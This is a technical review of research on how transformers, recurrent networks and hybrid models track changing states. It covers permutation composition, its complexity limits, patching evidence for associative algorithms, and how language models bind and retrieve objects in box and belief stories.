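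Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent to write out intermediate states learns S5. How far the model generalises beyond its training lengths depends on the task. In some tasks, exactly one change leads from any given state to any other, and the model generalises to much longer sequences. When the state is the place of one object among five, 24 of the 120 permutations in S5 send it from any given place to any other. Attention then has more distractors, and the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. Each round of training on its own longer solutions doubles this range.

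He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how much the content of the chain matters. They trained four-layer transformers on A5, the 60 permutations in S5 that can be made from an even number of swaps. With a chain that recorded every running product, the models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 permutations. When they replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

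### Models with a running state built in

Recurrent networks pass a state from each token to the next within a single layer, so they might seem to escape the problem altogether. Classical ones do. They apply a nonlinear function at every step and can follow any finite-state system, but the nonlinearity stops the hardware from processing the whole sequence at once during training. Modern designs use a linear update instead:

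$$S_t = A(x_t)\,S_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the stored state, and the token $x_t$ determines what the update keeps and what it adds. Because matrix multiplication is associative, software can combine neighbouring transitions during training, while the same layer updates its state one token at a time during generation. Both methods give the same states, apart from rounding, so the formula's dependence on the previous state doesn't fix the order of computation.

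Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that some of these recurrences gain nothing over transformers in this respect. If $A$ is diagonal, it multiplies each number in the state separately, so each number follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Writing this out gives

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big(a_{j+1}a_{j+2}\cdots a_t\big)\, b_j,$$

taking the starting value as zero. A TC0 circuit can multiply and add long lists of numbers, so it can evaluate this sum without following the recurrence. Mamba, a well-known design of this type, therefore can't track S5 at every length either, unless TC0 = NC1. The same is true when $A$ is the same for every token.

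Gated DeltaNet uses a matrix that mixes the numbers. Leaving out a factor that lets old information fade, its transition is

$$A_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ is a vector of length 1. This is the delta rule, which removes some or all of what the state holds in the direction $k_t$ before writing something new there. The original design keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) extended the range to 2, which allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, meaning that it can reverse a direction as well as shrink it. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the difference with $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$:

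$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two components stand for the contents of boxes A and B, the left matrix mixes them and the right matrix swaps them. When two different swaps share one box, the result depends on their order, and so does the product of their matrices. With five components, the layer can track five objects through any number of swaps.

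In *M2RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) group Gated DeltaNet with the diagonal models, although its update rule isn't diagonal. They propose returning to a nonlinear recurrence with a larger state, and their layer tracked S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. That test can't show an advantage over TC0, because S3 is soluble. They also prove that the layer can do anything a classical nonlinear network can.

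Negative eigenvalues may matter less for the soluble problems than theorists thought. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrence can't even compute parity without them, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction without negative eigenvalues that checks whether a string of identical symbols has even length, using rounding to alternate between even and odd.

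### Combining recurrence with attention

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it can't store an arbitrarily long list for later use, but attention can look up any item in the list. Merrill and colleagues designed a task called state-based recall that requires both state tracking and lookup. A program defines a long list of bits and five variables that each hold a position in the list. It then swaps the variables many times and asks for the bit at the position now held by the first variable. A hybrid model can use its recurrent layers to follow the swaps and an attention layer to fetch the bit. Merrill and colleagues prove that no recurrent network of fixed size can do this at every length, and neither can a transformer unless TC0 = NC1. In small models trained on the task, the hybrid stayed accurate as the problems grew, while the recurrent network and the transformer became less accurate.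 With filler tokens, hybrids can in theory solve every problem in NC1.

They also trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. It otherwise closely resembles Olmo 3, a transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long-text ability, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same context-extension method.

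These gains don't show that the model tracks state better. Evaluating code is the main practical example in the theory, but after the main training stage Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1 on coding and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After a further stage, Olmo Hybrid scored 32.9 and Olmo 3 scored 32.1. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why solving certain formal problems should help on unrelated benchmarks. They propose a separate theory that greater expressive power makes learning more efficient in general.

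### Finite lengths and trained models

The TC0 argument concerns sequences of unlimited length. It doesn't rule out a 32-layer model that tracks 100 or even 10,000 swaps of five objects, and it gives no length at which a particular model must fail. One study measured that length for A5 in models trained without a chain of thought but given the correct running product as a target at every position. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 permutations. One update per layer would have allowed at most 3, 5 and 9, so these models must have combined several permutations at once. Experiments on models trained to track permutations can show how they do this.

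Even when a shallow solution exists, training may not find it. He and colleagues also used a solvable group with 60 elements, for which a fixed number of layers is enough in principle. Without a chain of thought, their four-layer models got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128, the score expected from computing the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest. Off-the-shelf Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% on A5 without a chain of thought, on sequences of 4 to 16 permutations described in words. They did equally badly when the order of the changes made no difference, which the TC0 limit can't explain.

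StateBench, the benchmark built on the 2026 hierarchy, tests all four levels. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested on up to 64,000. Transformers didn't fully learn the general finite problems even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet models learned them at those lengths, but the version with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate only up to about ten times the training length. In theory, that version can represent a solution for every length. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet had perfect accuracy on soluble problems at every length tested.

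Language models trained on ordinary text did worse. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid reached about 90% on aperiodic problems but only chance on general finite ones, which had five possible answers. The hybrid had therefore not learned to use its extra expressive power. Four recent commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but fell to chance on soluble and general finite ones once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

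How much this matters outside puzzles depends on the changes that real texts contain. StateBench took programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the output. The counts clustered at very low and very high values. A high count suggests that a program does more than simple overwriting, but the measure doesn't distinguish soluble problems from those as hard as S5, so it can't show how often ordinary code contains problems that a fixed-depth transformer is thought to be unable to solve.

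## How trained models compose permutations

In theory, a model with a modest number of layers can follow a long shuffle by combining changes in pairs, but a trained model might use another method. Li and colleagues trained language models on shuffles, then used probes and patches to find out what the models had learned. They generated one million sequences of 100 permutations in S3 and S5 and kept a tenth for analysis. The model reads the permutations as tokens and has to give the arrangement of the objects after each one. Its predictions never go back in as input, so it can't use written-out states as a chain of thought.

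Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict ordinary text. Others use GPT-2, larger Pythia models, and versions of both families with random starting weights.

### Four candidate algorithms

Let $a_t$ be the $t$-th permutation and $s_t = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t$ the state after it, with the earliest permutation written first. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ now stand for the information that position $t$ holds after layer $l$. Every position starts with its own permutation, so $h_t^{(0)} = a_t$.

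In the *sequential* algorithm, which is incremental tracking, a position keeps its own permutation until its left neighbour has a finished state:

$$h_t^{(l)} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } l < t-1 \\ s_{t-1}\,a_t = s_t & \text{if } l = t-1 \\ s_t & \text{if } l > t-1. \end{cases}$$

In the *parallel* algorithm, every position reaches its finished state after the same number of layers $l_P$, however long the sequence is:

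$$h_t^{(l)} = s_t \quad \text{for all } l \ge l_P.$$

S3 allows this, because two rounds of counting are enough. For S5, no such method can work at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

The *associative* algorithm is parallel composition. Each layer doubles the length of the block that a position covers:

$$h_t^{(l)} = \begin{cases} h_{t-2^{l-1}}^{(l-1)}\; h_t^{(l-1)} & \text{if } t > 2^{l-1} \\ h_t^{(l-1)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

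After layer $l$, position $t$ holds the product of the last $2^l$ permutations, or of all of them if there are fewer.

Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the fourth method, the *parity-associative* algorithm. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to make, and this parity is easy to track because it only requires counting the odd permutations. Each position holds two items, the parity $\varepsilon$ of its state and a remainder $\kappa$, which contains whatever else is needed to identify the state:

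$$\varepsilon_t = \big(\varepsilon(a_1) + \dots + \varepsilon(a_t)\big) \bmod 2, \qquad \kappa_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{comp}\big(\kappa_{t-2^{l-1}}^{(l-1)},\, \kappa_t^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The model computes the parity at every position within the first few layers, then builds up the remainder by doubling. The formula leaves the operation "comp" unspecified because different training runs seem to learn different versions of it.

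Here is the associative algorithm on four swaps of five objects. Each entry in the last three rows is the order that the stored block produces from 1 2 3 4 5.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 1st and 2nd | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 4th | 4th and 5th |
| Correct state | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 4 1 5 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| Before layer 1 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 1 3 2 4 5 | 1 2 4 3 5 | 1 2 3 5 4 |
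| After layer 1 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 2 4 5 3 |
| After layer 2 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 4 1 5 | 2 3 4 5 1 |

After layer 1, position 4 holds the arrangement 1 2 4 5 3, which never occurs in this shuffle. It represents the instruction "move the third object to the end". In layer 2, the model applies this instruction to the arrangement at position 2, where object 1 is third, so object 1 moves to the end.

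The sequential algorithm needs 99 layers to compose 100 permutations. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) proves that in any transformer that builds each state from the one before, the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of permutations. Doubling needs seven layers for 100 permutations, since six layers can compose at most $2^6 = 64$ and seven can compose up to $2^7 = 128$.

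### Evidence for doubling

The trained models were generally near-perfect up to about the length of their training sequences. Pythia-160M therefore can't be making just one update per layer, because it could compute at most 13 states that way. It could still be using a mixed method, such as merging permutations into blocks of ten and then working through the blocks in order.

The roughly exponential curves from prefix patching fit doubling better, and the accuracy of state probes rose with depth in the same way. Every model that Li and colleagues analysed with both methods fell into one of two groups, associative or parity-associative, and the two methods always put a model in the same group. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation, and no fully parallel solution even for S3, where one exists.

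Two further patching tests check for a running state. The first set the vectors at a run of positions just before the last one to zero. The deeper the layer, the longer the run that could be deleted without changing the answer. A running state would produce the opposite pattern, because the last position would need its immediate neighbour until the final update. The second test deleted one position at a time. In the early layers, any deletion did serious damage. In later layers, only certain positions mattered, and these were spaced further apart as depth increased, until none mattered in the last layers.

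The strongest attention links in the associative models also form a rough tree, with each layer reaching further back than the one before. The tree has redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues suspect it is several overlapping trees, because the model has to produce 100 answers at once.

### Models that find the parity first

In the parity-associative models, a few attention heads in early layers attend mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The top two heads scored 90% and 86% in an S3 model and 84% and 81% in an S5 model. No head in the associative models scored above 6%.

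Patching confirms that these models handle parity separately. When the final states of the clean and corrupted sequences have the same parity, patching gives the usual exponential curve. When the parities differ, it gives a roughly flat cut-off at around layers 3 to 5. After those layers, the last position already contains the corrupted parity, so restoring the earlier positions recovers other information about the clean state but leaves the answer with the wrong parity. In the associative models, both kinds of pair give the same exponential curve.

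In the S3 models, a probe at about layer 2 assigns the correct state a probability of one third on long sequences. S3 has three even and three odd permutations, so one third is the probability expected if the probe can recover only the parity. In associative models, the parity becomes linearly readable only at the last layer, or never.

In the upper layers of the parity-associative S3 models, the vectors for the six states form a triangular prism, with the three even states at the corners of one triangle and the three odd states at the corners of the other. Each even state sits opposite an odd one, but the pairs differ between training runs. In one pairing, swapping objects 1 and 2 turns each state into its partner. The 120 states of S5 don't separate as neatly in three dimensions. One S5 model still had parity along one axis, with four clusters that depended on the position of object 1.

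These S3 models learn half of the constant-depth shortcut. They count the swaps in parallel, but then use doubling instead of adding up signed rotations.

### How training settles the choice

The two types look different early in training. Associative models improve on parity and state together, and get longer sequences right as training goes on. Parity-associative models first learn the parity over all 100 positions and only then begin to get the states right. They usually converge more slowly and end with a higher loss.

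Parity-associative models also do worse than associative models on long sequences. Li and colleagues defined the cut-off as the sequence length at which accuracy falls below 98%. In associative models, the cut-off is the same for parity and state. In parity-associative models, the parity cut-off is longer, so at some lengths the model still accurately predicts whether the arrangement is even or odd, but not the arrangement itself. One experiment trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five learned to handle sequences of 25 permutations. The two associative models could then handle 50 without further training, but the three parity-associative models could not.

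Even the associative models fail not far beyond their training length. If each layer doubled the number of permutations a model could compose, 12 layers could handle 4,096. The models have therefore learned something narrower than the algorithm they resemble. Mozer and colleagues, who argue against feedforward tracking, similarly class this work among the clever solutions that depth-limited models find for sequences of a particular finite length.

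Sometimes the order of the training data alone decides which type emerges. Size has little effect, but architecture and starting weights matter:

| Model and preparation | Type learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | About half of each |
| Pythia, already trained on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random starting weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| Either family, first trained on artificial documents with topics | Associative |
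| Either family, first trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |

The words in the artificial documents were the six S3 permutations, and their frequencies varied by topic. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect, so the statistical structure must matter, though it isn't clear why. The parity exercise moved even pretrained Pythia models away from the associative method, which they otherwise usually use.

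### Combined moves instead of past states

In the associative algorithm, most of the information in the middle layers describes changes. After six layers, for example, position 100 holds the combined effect of permutations 37 to 100, which determines where each object would move but not where any object is. In layer 7, position 100 combines this effect with the finished state at position 36. As in the parity example, it uses a completed earlier state, but not the one just before it.

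This account of the middle layers is partly an inference. Patching shows which positions matter at each layer, and the pattern is hard to explain without blocks such as permutations 37 to 100. But the study probed the activations only for states and parities, not for the product of a block.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* uses a different kind of test, based on what information a model retains when it can no longer identify the exact state. Suppose it records only the position of object 1. A model that keeps a running state can still update that position, because the next permutation determines where an object in that place goes. A model that combines blocks needs more information, because a block that records only where it sends the object in first place can't show where object 1 goes if it enters the block in third place. Parity works for both methods, since the parities of two neighbouring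 blocks add up. The paper proves a general version, in which only certain ways of grouping the states allow blocks to be combined, while many more allow one-at-a-time updates.

Zhang and Li compared small transformers with recurrent networks. On S5, all five of their four-layer transformers ended up getting only the parity right on long sequences. The recurrent networks also went through stages that a running state can support but combining blocks can't. The clearest case is A5, the even permutations of five objects, where no partial grouping of the permutations is preserved when blocks are combined. Transformers scored at chance on A5 beyond the short sequences they could solve exactly. All six recurrent networks that learned the task went through a stage in which they got the positions of two objects right, which leaves three possible arrangements.

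Patching showed that the recurrent networks used this partial state. Zhang and Li replaced a few directions of a network's stored state with those from another sequence, then continued with the original inputs. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the other sequence's state as the new inputs updated it. This is positive evidence of incremental tracking, and the permutation experiments on standard transformers have produced no comparable result. Zhang and Li describe the difference between the architectures as an observation, not a proven limit. One transformer showed such a stage after they added a connection that feeds representations from earlier positions back into the model.

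Their results also complicate the doubling account. After five million training updates, a four-layer transformer tracked S4 exactly for only the first nine permutations. Over positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but its choice among the 12 states with that parity was no better than chance. Beyond the range that such models tracked exactly, shuffling the earlier permutations barely changed their predictions, which suggests that they were counting permutations rather than composing them in order.

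Counting can recover more than parity. For A4, the 12 even permutations of four objects, counting identifies which of three classes contains the current state, and each class has four states. A transformer found the right class 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. The parity stage that Li and colleagues saw early in training may therefore be one case of a more general stage in which models learn only what counting can recover, and some models never learn more than that.

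### How much depth it takes

Too few layers could explain why those models stopped there, since four rounds of doubling cover only 16 permutations. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer scored about 10% on S5 sequences of length 12 and was at chance from length 16. Training it 40 times longer didn't help at those lengths. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues prove that the two-layer networks they study can learn such products perfectly only if their width grows exponentially with sequence length. They also construct deeper networks that avoid this growth by combining neighbouring pairs.

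Trained transformers seem to need more than one layer per doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models of different depths on A5 for *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) and fitted the depth $d$ needed for sequences of length $n$:

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8.$$

Logarithmic growth in depth is expected from parallel composition, although depth alone can't identify the algorithm. The formula gives about 16 layers for 100 permutations, but Li and colleagues succeeded with 12 on S5, so the rate evidently depends on the model and the training.

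### From permutation tokens to sentences

Li and colleagues trained small models on a synthetic task and gave them the correct state at every position, which ordinary text does not provide. An early version of their paper said it was an open question whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language.

In a first test added in the published version, Li and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on S3 shuffles written as sentences, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front", and had it predict the state at the final full stop. Models with and without pretraining on text both showed the exponential curves. The pretrained model looked parity-associative and the other looked more like the plain associative type, the reverse of the usual pattern for Pythia with permutation tokens. The pretrained model also finished the computation in earlier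 layers, perhaps because it could reuse what it had learned about language. But both models had been trained specifically to track shuffles, and the sentences had almost no variety.

In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li concludes that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The article suggests that larger models would probably behave the same way after similar training, because size made little difference in the experiments. That is a reasonable guess about fine-tuned models, but it gives little reason to expect the same of models without that training. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Olmo 3 scored at chance on StateBench's general finite problems even in the best of six formats. If pretraining on text had produced a reliable scan for arbitrary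 permutations, Olmo 3 should have beaten chance in at least one format.

The gradual build-up over layers may not carry over to other tasks either. Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, compared the layers at which the state becomes readable in several architectures. For parity, transformers built it up gradually, while recurrent networks and Mamba concentrated it in late layers. For nested brackets of limited depth, the pattern reversed, including in a fine-tuned Pythia-160M. Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B on stories about boxes, without training it on the task, and found no layer-by-layer build-up of successive states.

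## How language models bind objects to boxes

A language model can often answer questions about boxes without any training on shuffles. The easiest case is a story that describes the boxes and then changes nothing. The model still has to represent which object goes with which box, which researchers call binding. A record of which words appeared isn't enough, because "The key is in box A and the coin is in box B" uses the same words as "The coin is in box A and the key is in box B".

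### From beakers to boxes

In early work, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for the state itself by training probes on two language models that read texts from two simple worlds. TextWorld generates text-based games. Alchemy is about beakers of coloured liquid, and each text gives the starting contents of every beaker, followed by actions that change them.

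They measured how often the probe got every fact about an entity right, and how often it got the whole state right. These scores can differ widely. If a probe is right about each of seven beakers 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it is right about all seven only 48% of the time. Their main finding was that the probes could recover the states of single entities from both models in both worlds. Most of this ability seemed to come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

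The opening description is enough to get any untouched beaker right, just as it is for boxes that no swap touches, so the finding is weaker evidence for a running state than it may seem. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also tested Alchemy, using the models' predictions instead of their activations, and reports results that contradict those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

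Kim and Schuster introduced the boxes test in 2023, which also measures what a model predicts. A text places objects in seven boxes, may then add, remove or move objects, and ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete with the right contents. According to Tang and colleagues, pretrained transformers showed a real but limited ability to follow several changes, and later work found that training on code improves this ability significantly.

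### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model marks each box and its object with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. If the key is in box A and the coin is in box B, the vectors at "A" and "key" both contain tag 1, and the vectors at "B" and "coin" both contain tag 2. When the text continues "Box B contains the", the model looks up the object with the same tag as B.

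Their hypothesis is that the model simply adds the tag to the vector for the word:

$$h_{\text{key}} = f(\text{key}) + b_1, \qquad h_{\text{coin}} = f(\text{coin}) + b_2.$$

The box labels also have tags, $b'_1$ and $b'_2$, which the model matches to the object tags. The tags can't be observed directly, but averaging over many texts gives the difference $\Delta = b_2 - b_1$. Adding $\Delta$ to the key's vector and subtracting it from the coin's vector exchanges their tags. The words don't move, but the model should now answer that box A contains the coin. Exchanging the box tags should have the same effect, and exchanging both pairs should restore the original answers.

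Feng and Steinhardt ran this test with people and countries, using sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France". They asked Meta's LLaMA-30B which city each of two people lived in. They calibrated the scores, partly because the model tends to favour countries that come later in the text.

| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
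| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the model keeps a running state. They replaced the vectors for one country, at every layer, with those for a country from another text, and left the vectors at all other positions in the description as they were. If the model had read its answer from a summary at a later position, such as the final full stop, it would still have given the old answer, because that summary was unchanged. Instead, its answer matched the new vectors. The model evidently looked up the fact where the text had stated it.

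The tags also seem fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in a task with three people and substituted tags estimated from sentences about favourite fruits. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for tags from the task itself and 33% for guessing. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. But a model fine-tuned to follow instructions used another method for multiple-choice questions, storing each option's letter and text together at the end of the option.

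### A circuit of four groups of attention heads

Binding IDs describe what a model stores. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that use such information. They studied Llama-7B on a version of the boxes test in which the contents never change. A typical text starts "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and, after five more boxes, ends "Box F contains the". They put each object before its box so that the model couldn't answer by finding an earlier match for the prompt and copying the next word.

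They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from an unrelated text, and kept the connections whose replacement did the most damage to the right answer. This led them from the output back to four groups of attention heads. In the order in which information flows, the groups are:

1. *Structure Readers* (5 heads) work at the first "F" and attend mainly to the words in its clause. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish what information these heads carry.
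2. *Position Detectors* (20 heads) work at the second "F", in the prompt. They attend to the first "F" and pick up where the right object comes in the list.
3. *Position Transmitters* (7 heads) work at the final "the" and copy this information from the second "F".
4. *Value Fetchers* (40 heads) also work at the final "the". They use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word to the output.

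The Value Fetchers attend to "apple" itself, even though the column of the label "F" could hold a copy of the object, since "F" comes after "apple" in the description.

When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit still got 66% of answers right, the same as the full model. Random sets of the same number of heads got almost none right. But the circuit is not complete. Without the Value Fetchers, the full model still got 19% right and the circuit got none, so heads outside the circuit can partly replace them. The circuit also accounts for most of the performance of two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which scored 82% in full and 72% to 73% with the circuit alone.

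The evidence that the middle groups carry a position comes from patching between texts with different objects and labels. If one text asks about the first box in its list and another asks about the third, patching the Position Transmitters from the second text into the first should make the model name the third object in the first text. The model named the predicted object in only 35% of cases when the second text began with irrelevant words, and in 25% when it began with an extra object and box. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model numbers the pairs from the start of the text, since an extra pair disturbs the position more than extra words do.

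This kind of position is different from a token's location in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the location information that attention uses, so that two people appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. Once a pair has its number, the number stays with the pair's vectors even if their apparent location changes.

### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern, called a lookback, that fits this kind of retrieval. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "first box". One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token next to the *payload*, the information that the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model needs an answer. In attention, the pointer forms the query, the address forms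 the key, and the value carries the payload. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the pointer's token.

They studied stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person neither filled it nor saw it filled. Llama-3-70B, the main model in the study, got 95% of such questions right. It seems to answer in two lookbacks:

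- In the *binding lookback*, the address consists of order tags for the person and the container (first or second), stored at the word for the drink. The payload is the drink's own order tag.
- In the *answer lookback*, that order tag becomes the pointer, and the payload is the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues used two stories. In the original, Carla's cup comes second and contains coffee. In the other, it comes first and contains tea. They asked about the cup in the original story and replaced the activations at the colon before the answer with those from the other story. After layer 56, this patch made the model answer "tea", so the colon already held the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is wrong for both stories. This answer is the clearest evidence that the colon at that stage held something like "the first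 drink" and not yet the name of any drink.

Another test supports the idea of two copies. Changing the order tags at the people and containers redirected the answer only when the researchers froze the vectors at the drinks, because otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

Some of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know about the coffee. The model handles this with a third lookback. Patching the sentence from a story in which Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee", but only between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In between, the patch had to cover both places, which is expected if the address is in one and the pointer is in the other. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is the order tag of the person being watched.

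These results are consistent with the model computing Bob's beliefs when it processes the question. They show no sign that it keeps a complete list of his beliefs and updates it as the story goes on. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this method because a story doesn't determine which question will follow, so it helps to label facts that might be useful later instead of answering every possible question in advance.

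Each story has only two people, two containers and two drinks, so "first" and "second" are enough to tell apart items of the same kind. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answers correctly.

### Where position fails

Longer lists need more than order numbers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters with up to 20 groups of entities, and found three signals that lead a model to its answer. To separate them, they patched the last token before the answer from one text into another. Here is a short case:

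- Original: the bottle is in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N. Which box is the rock in?
- Source of the patch: the bottle is in box Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N. Which box is the pen in?

| Signal that the patch carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional: "the third pair" | Q |
| Lexical: "the pair with the pen" | A |
| Reflexive: "the token for box C" | C |
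| No effect | N |

The *positional* signal is the order number from the earlier studies. The *lexical* signal is the word in the question, which the model uses to find the word paired with it. The *reflexive* signal is a pointer to the answer's own token. The model needs this pointer because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. In "the coin is in box B", the column at "coin" can't contain information about B, so a search for an object labelled "B" would fail. But the column at "B" can store a pointer to "coin". When the question mentions B, the model fetches this pointer and follows it to "coin".

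A pointer to "coin" and the word "coin" would give the same result in this test, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used source texts whose answer did not occur in the original text. The patched model did not produce that answer, so the patch carried a pointer that had no target in the original text. When they applied the same patch one layer later, the model produced the word.

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the model's answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model's information about position were only approximate. Feng and Steinhardt had found a similar weakness in binding IDs, where the model confused two pairs when their tag vectors were too close together.

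Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula for the score of the answer from group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals indicate. The positional term is a bell curve, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest for groups in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for a small Gemma model scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

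In an ordinary text, the three signals point to the same group, and the two more precise ones make up for the imprecise positional signal. This works less well in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

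### Carrying facts forward without a summary

In all these experiments, the facts stay at the tokens where the text states them. A model can retrieve a fact from there thousands of tokens later, without copying it from position to position or keeping a summary of all the boxes. Retrieving facts at the query avoids the limit of one layer per update. Llama-3-70B needs several lookbacks to answer a question about a belief, but the number depends on the question, so a longer story doesn't necessarily require more layers.

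The tags do depend on earlier text, because a model has to know how many pairs came before a pair to number it. Attention can compute this count in parallel, as it does for parity, and the count does not include the contents of any earlier box.

This method is especially well suited to descriptions that never change, because the stored facts remain true. After a swap, the tag on the key still links it to its old box. Oh and Demberg found that models nevertheless fetch the object from its first mention in the text, so the models have to adjust the tag they search for.

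## What language models do when the contents of the boxes change

When a model reads that somebody has moved an object, it could immediately work out the new contents of every box. Or it could leave the old tags in place, store some information about the change, and combine the two when it is asked a question. Tang and colleagues looked for these methods in stories where people add, remove and move objects, and Oh and Demberg did so in stories where people swap the contents of two boxes. The results of both studies favour the second method, but later evidence suggests that models carry part of the state forward as they read.

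### Probing for the contents of every box

Tang and colleagues used stories with seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to twelve changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1". Each story ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained heavily on code. The researchers also ran checks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

The search for the whole state used a separate probe for each of the 100 possible objects, with eight options: the seven boxes and "not present". On objects that the story mentions, accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. A second set of probes only had to classify whether each object was in the queried box, and reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A third set could identify which objects the story had mentioned, so the model has information about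 the other objects at this point, but apparently not sorted by box.

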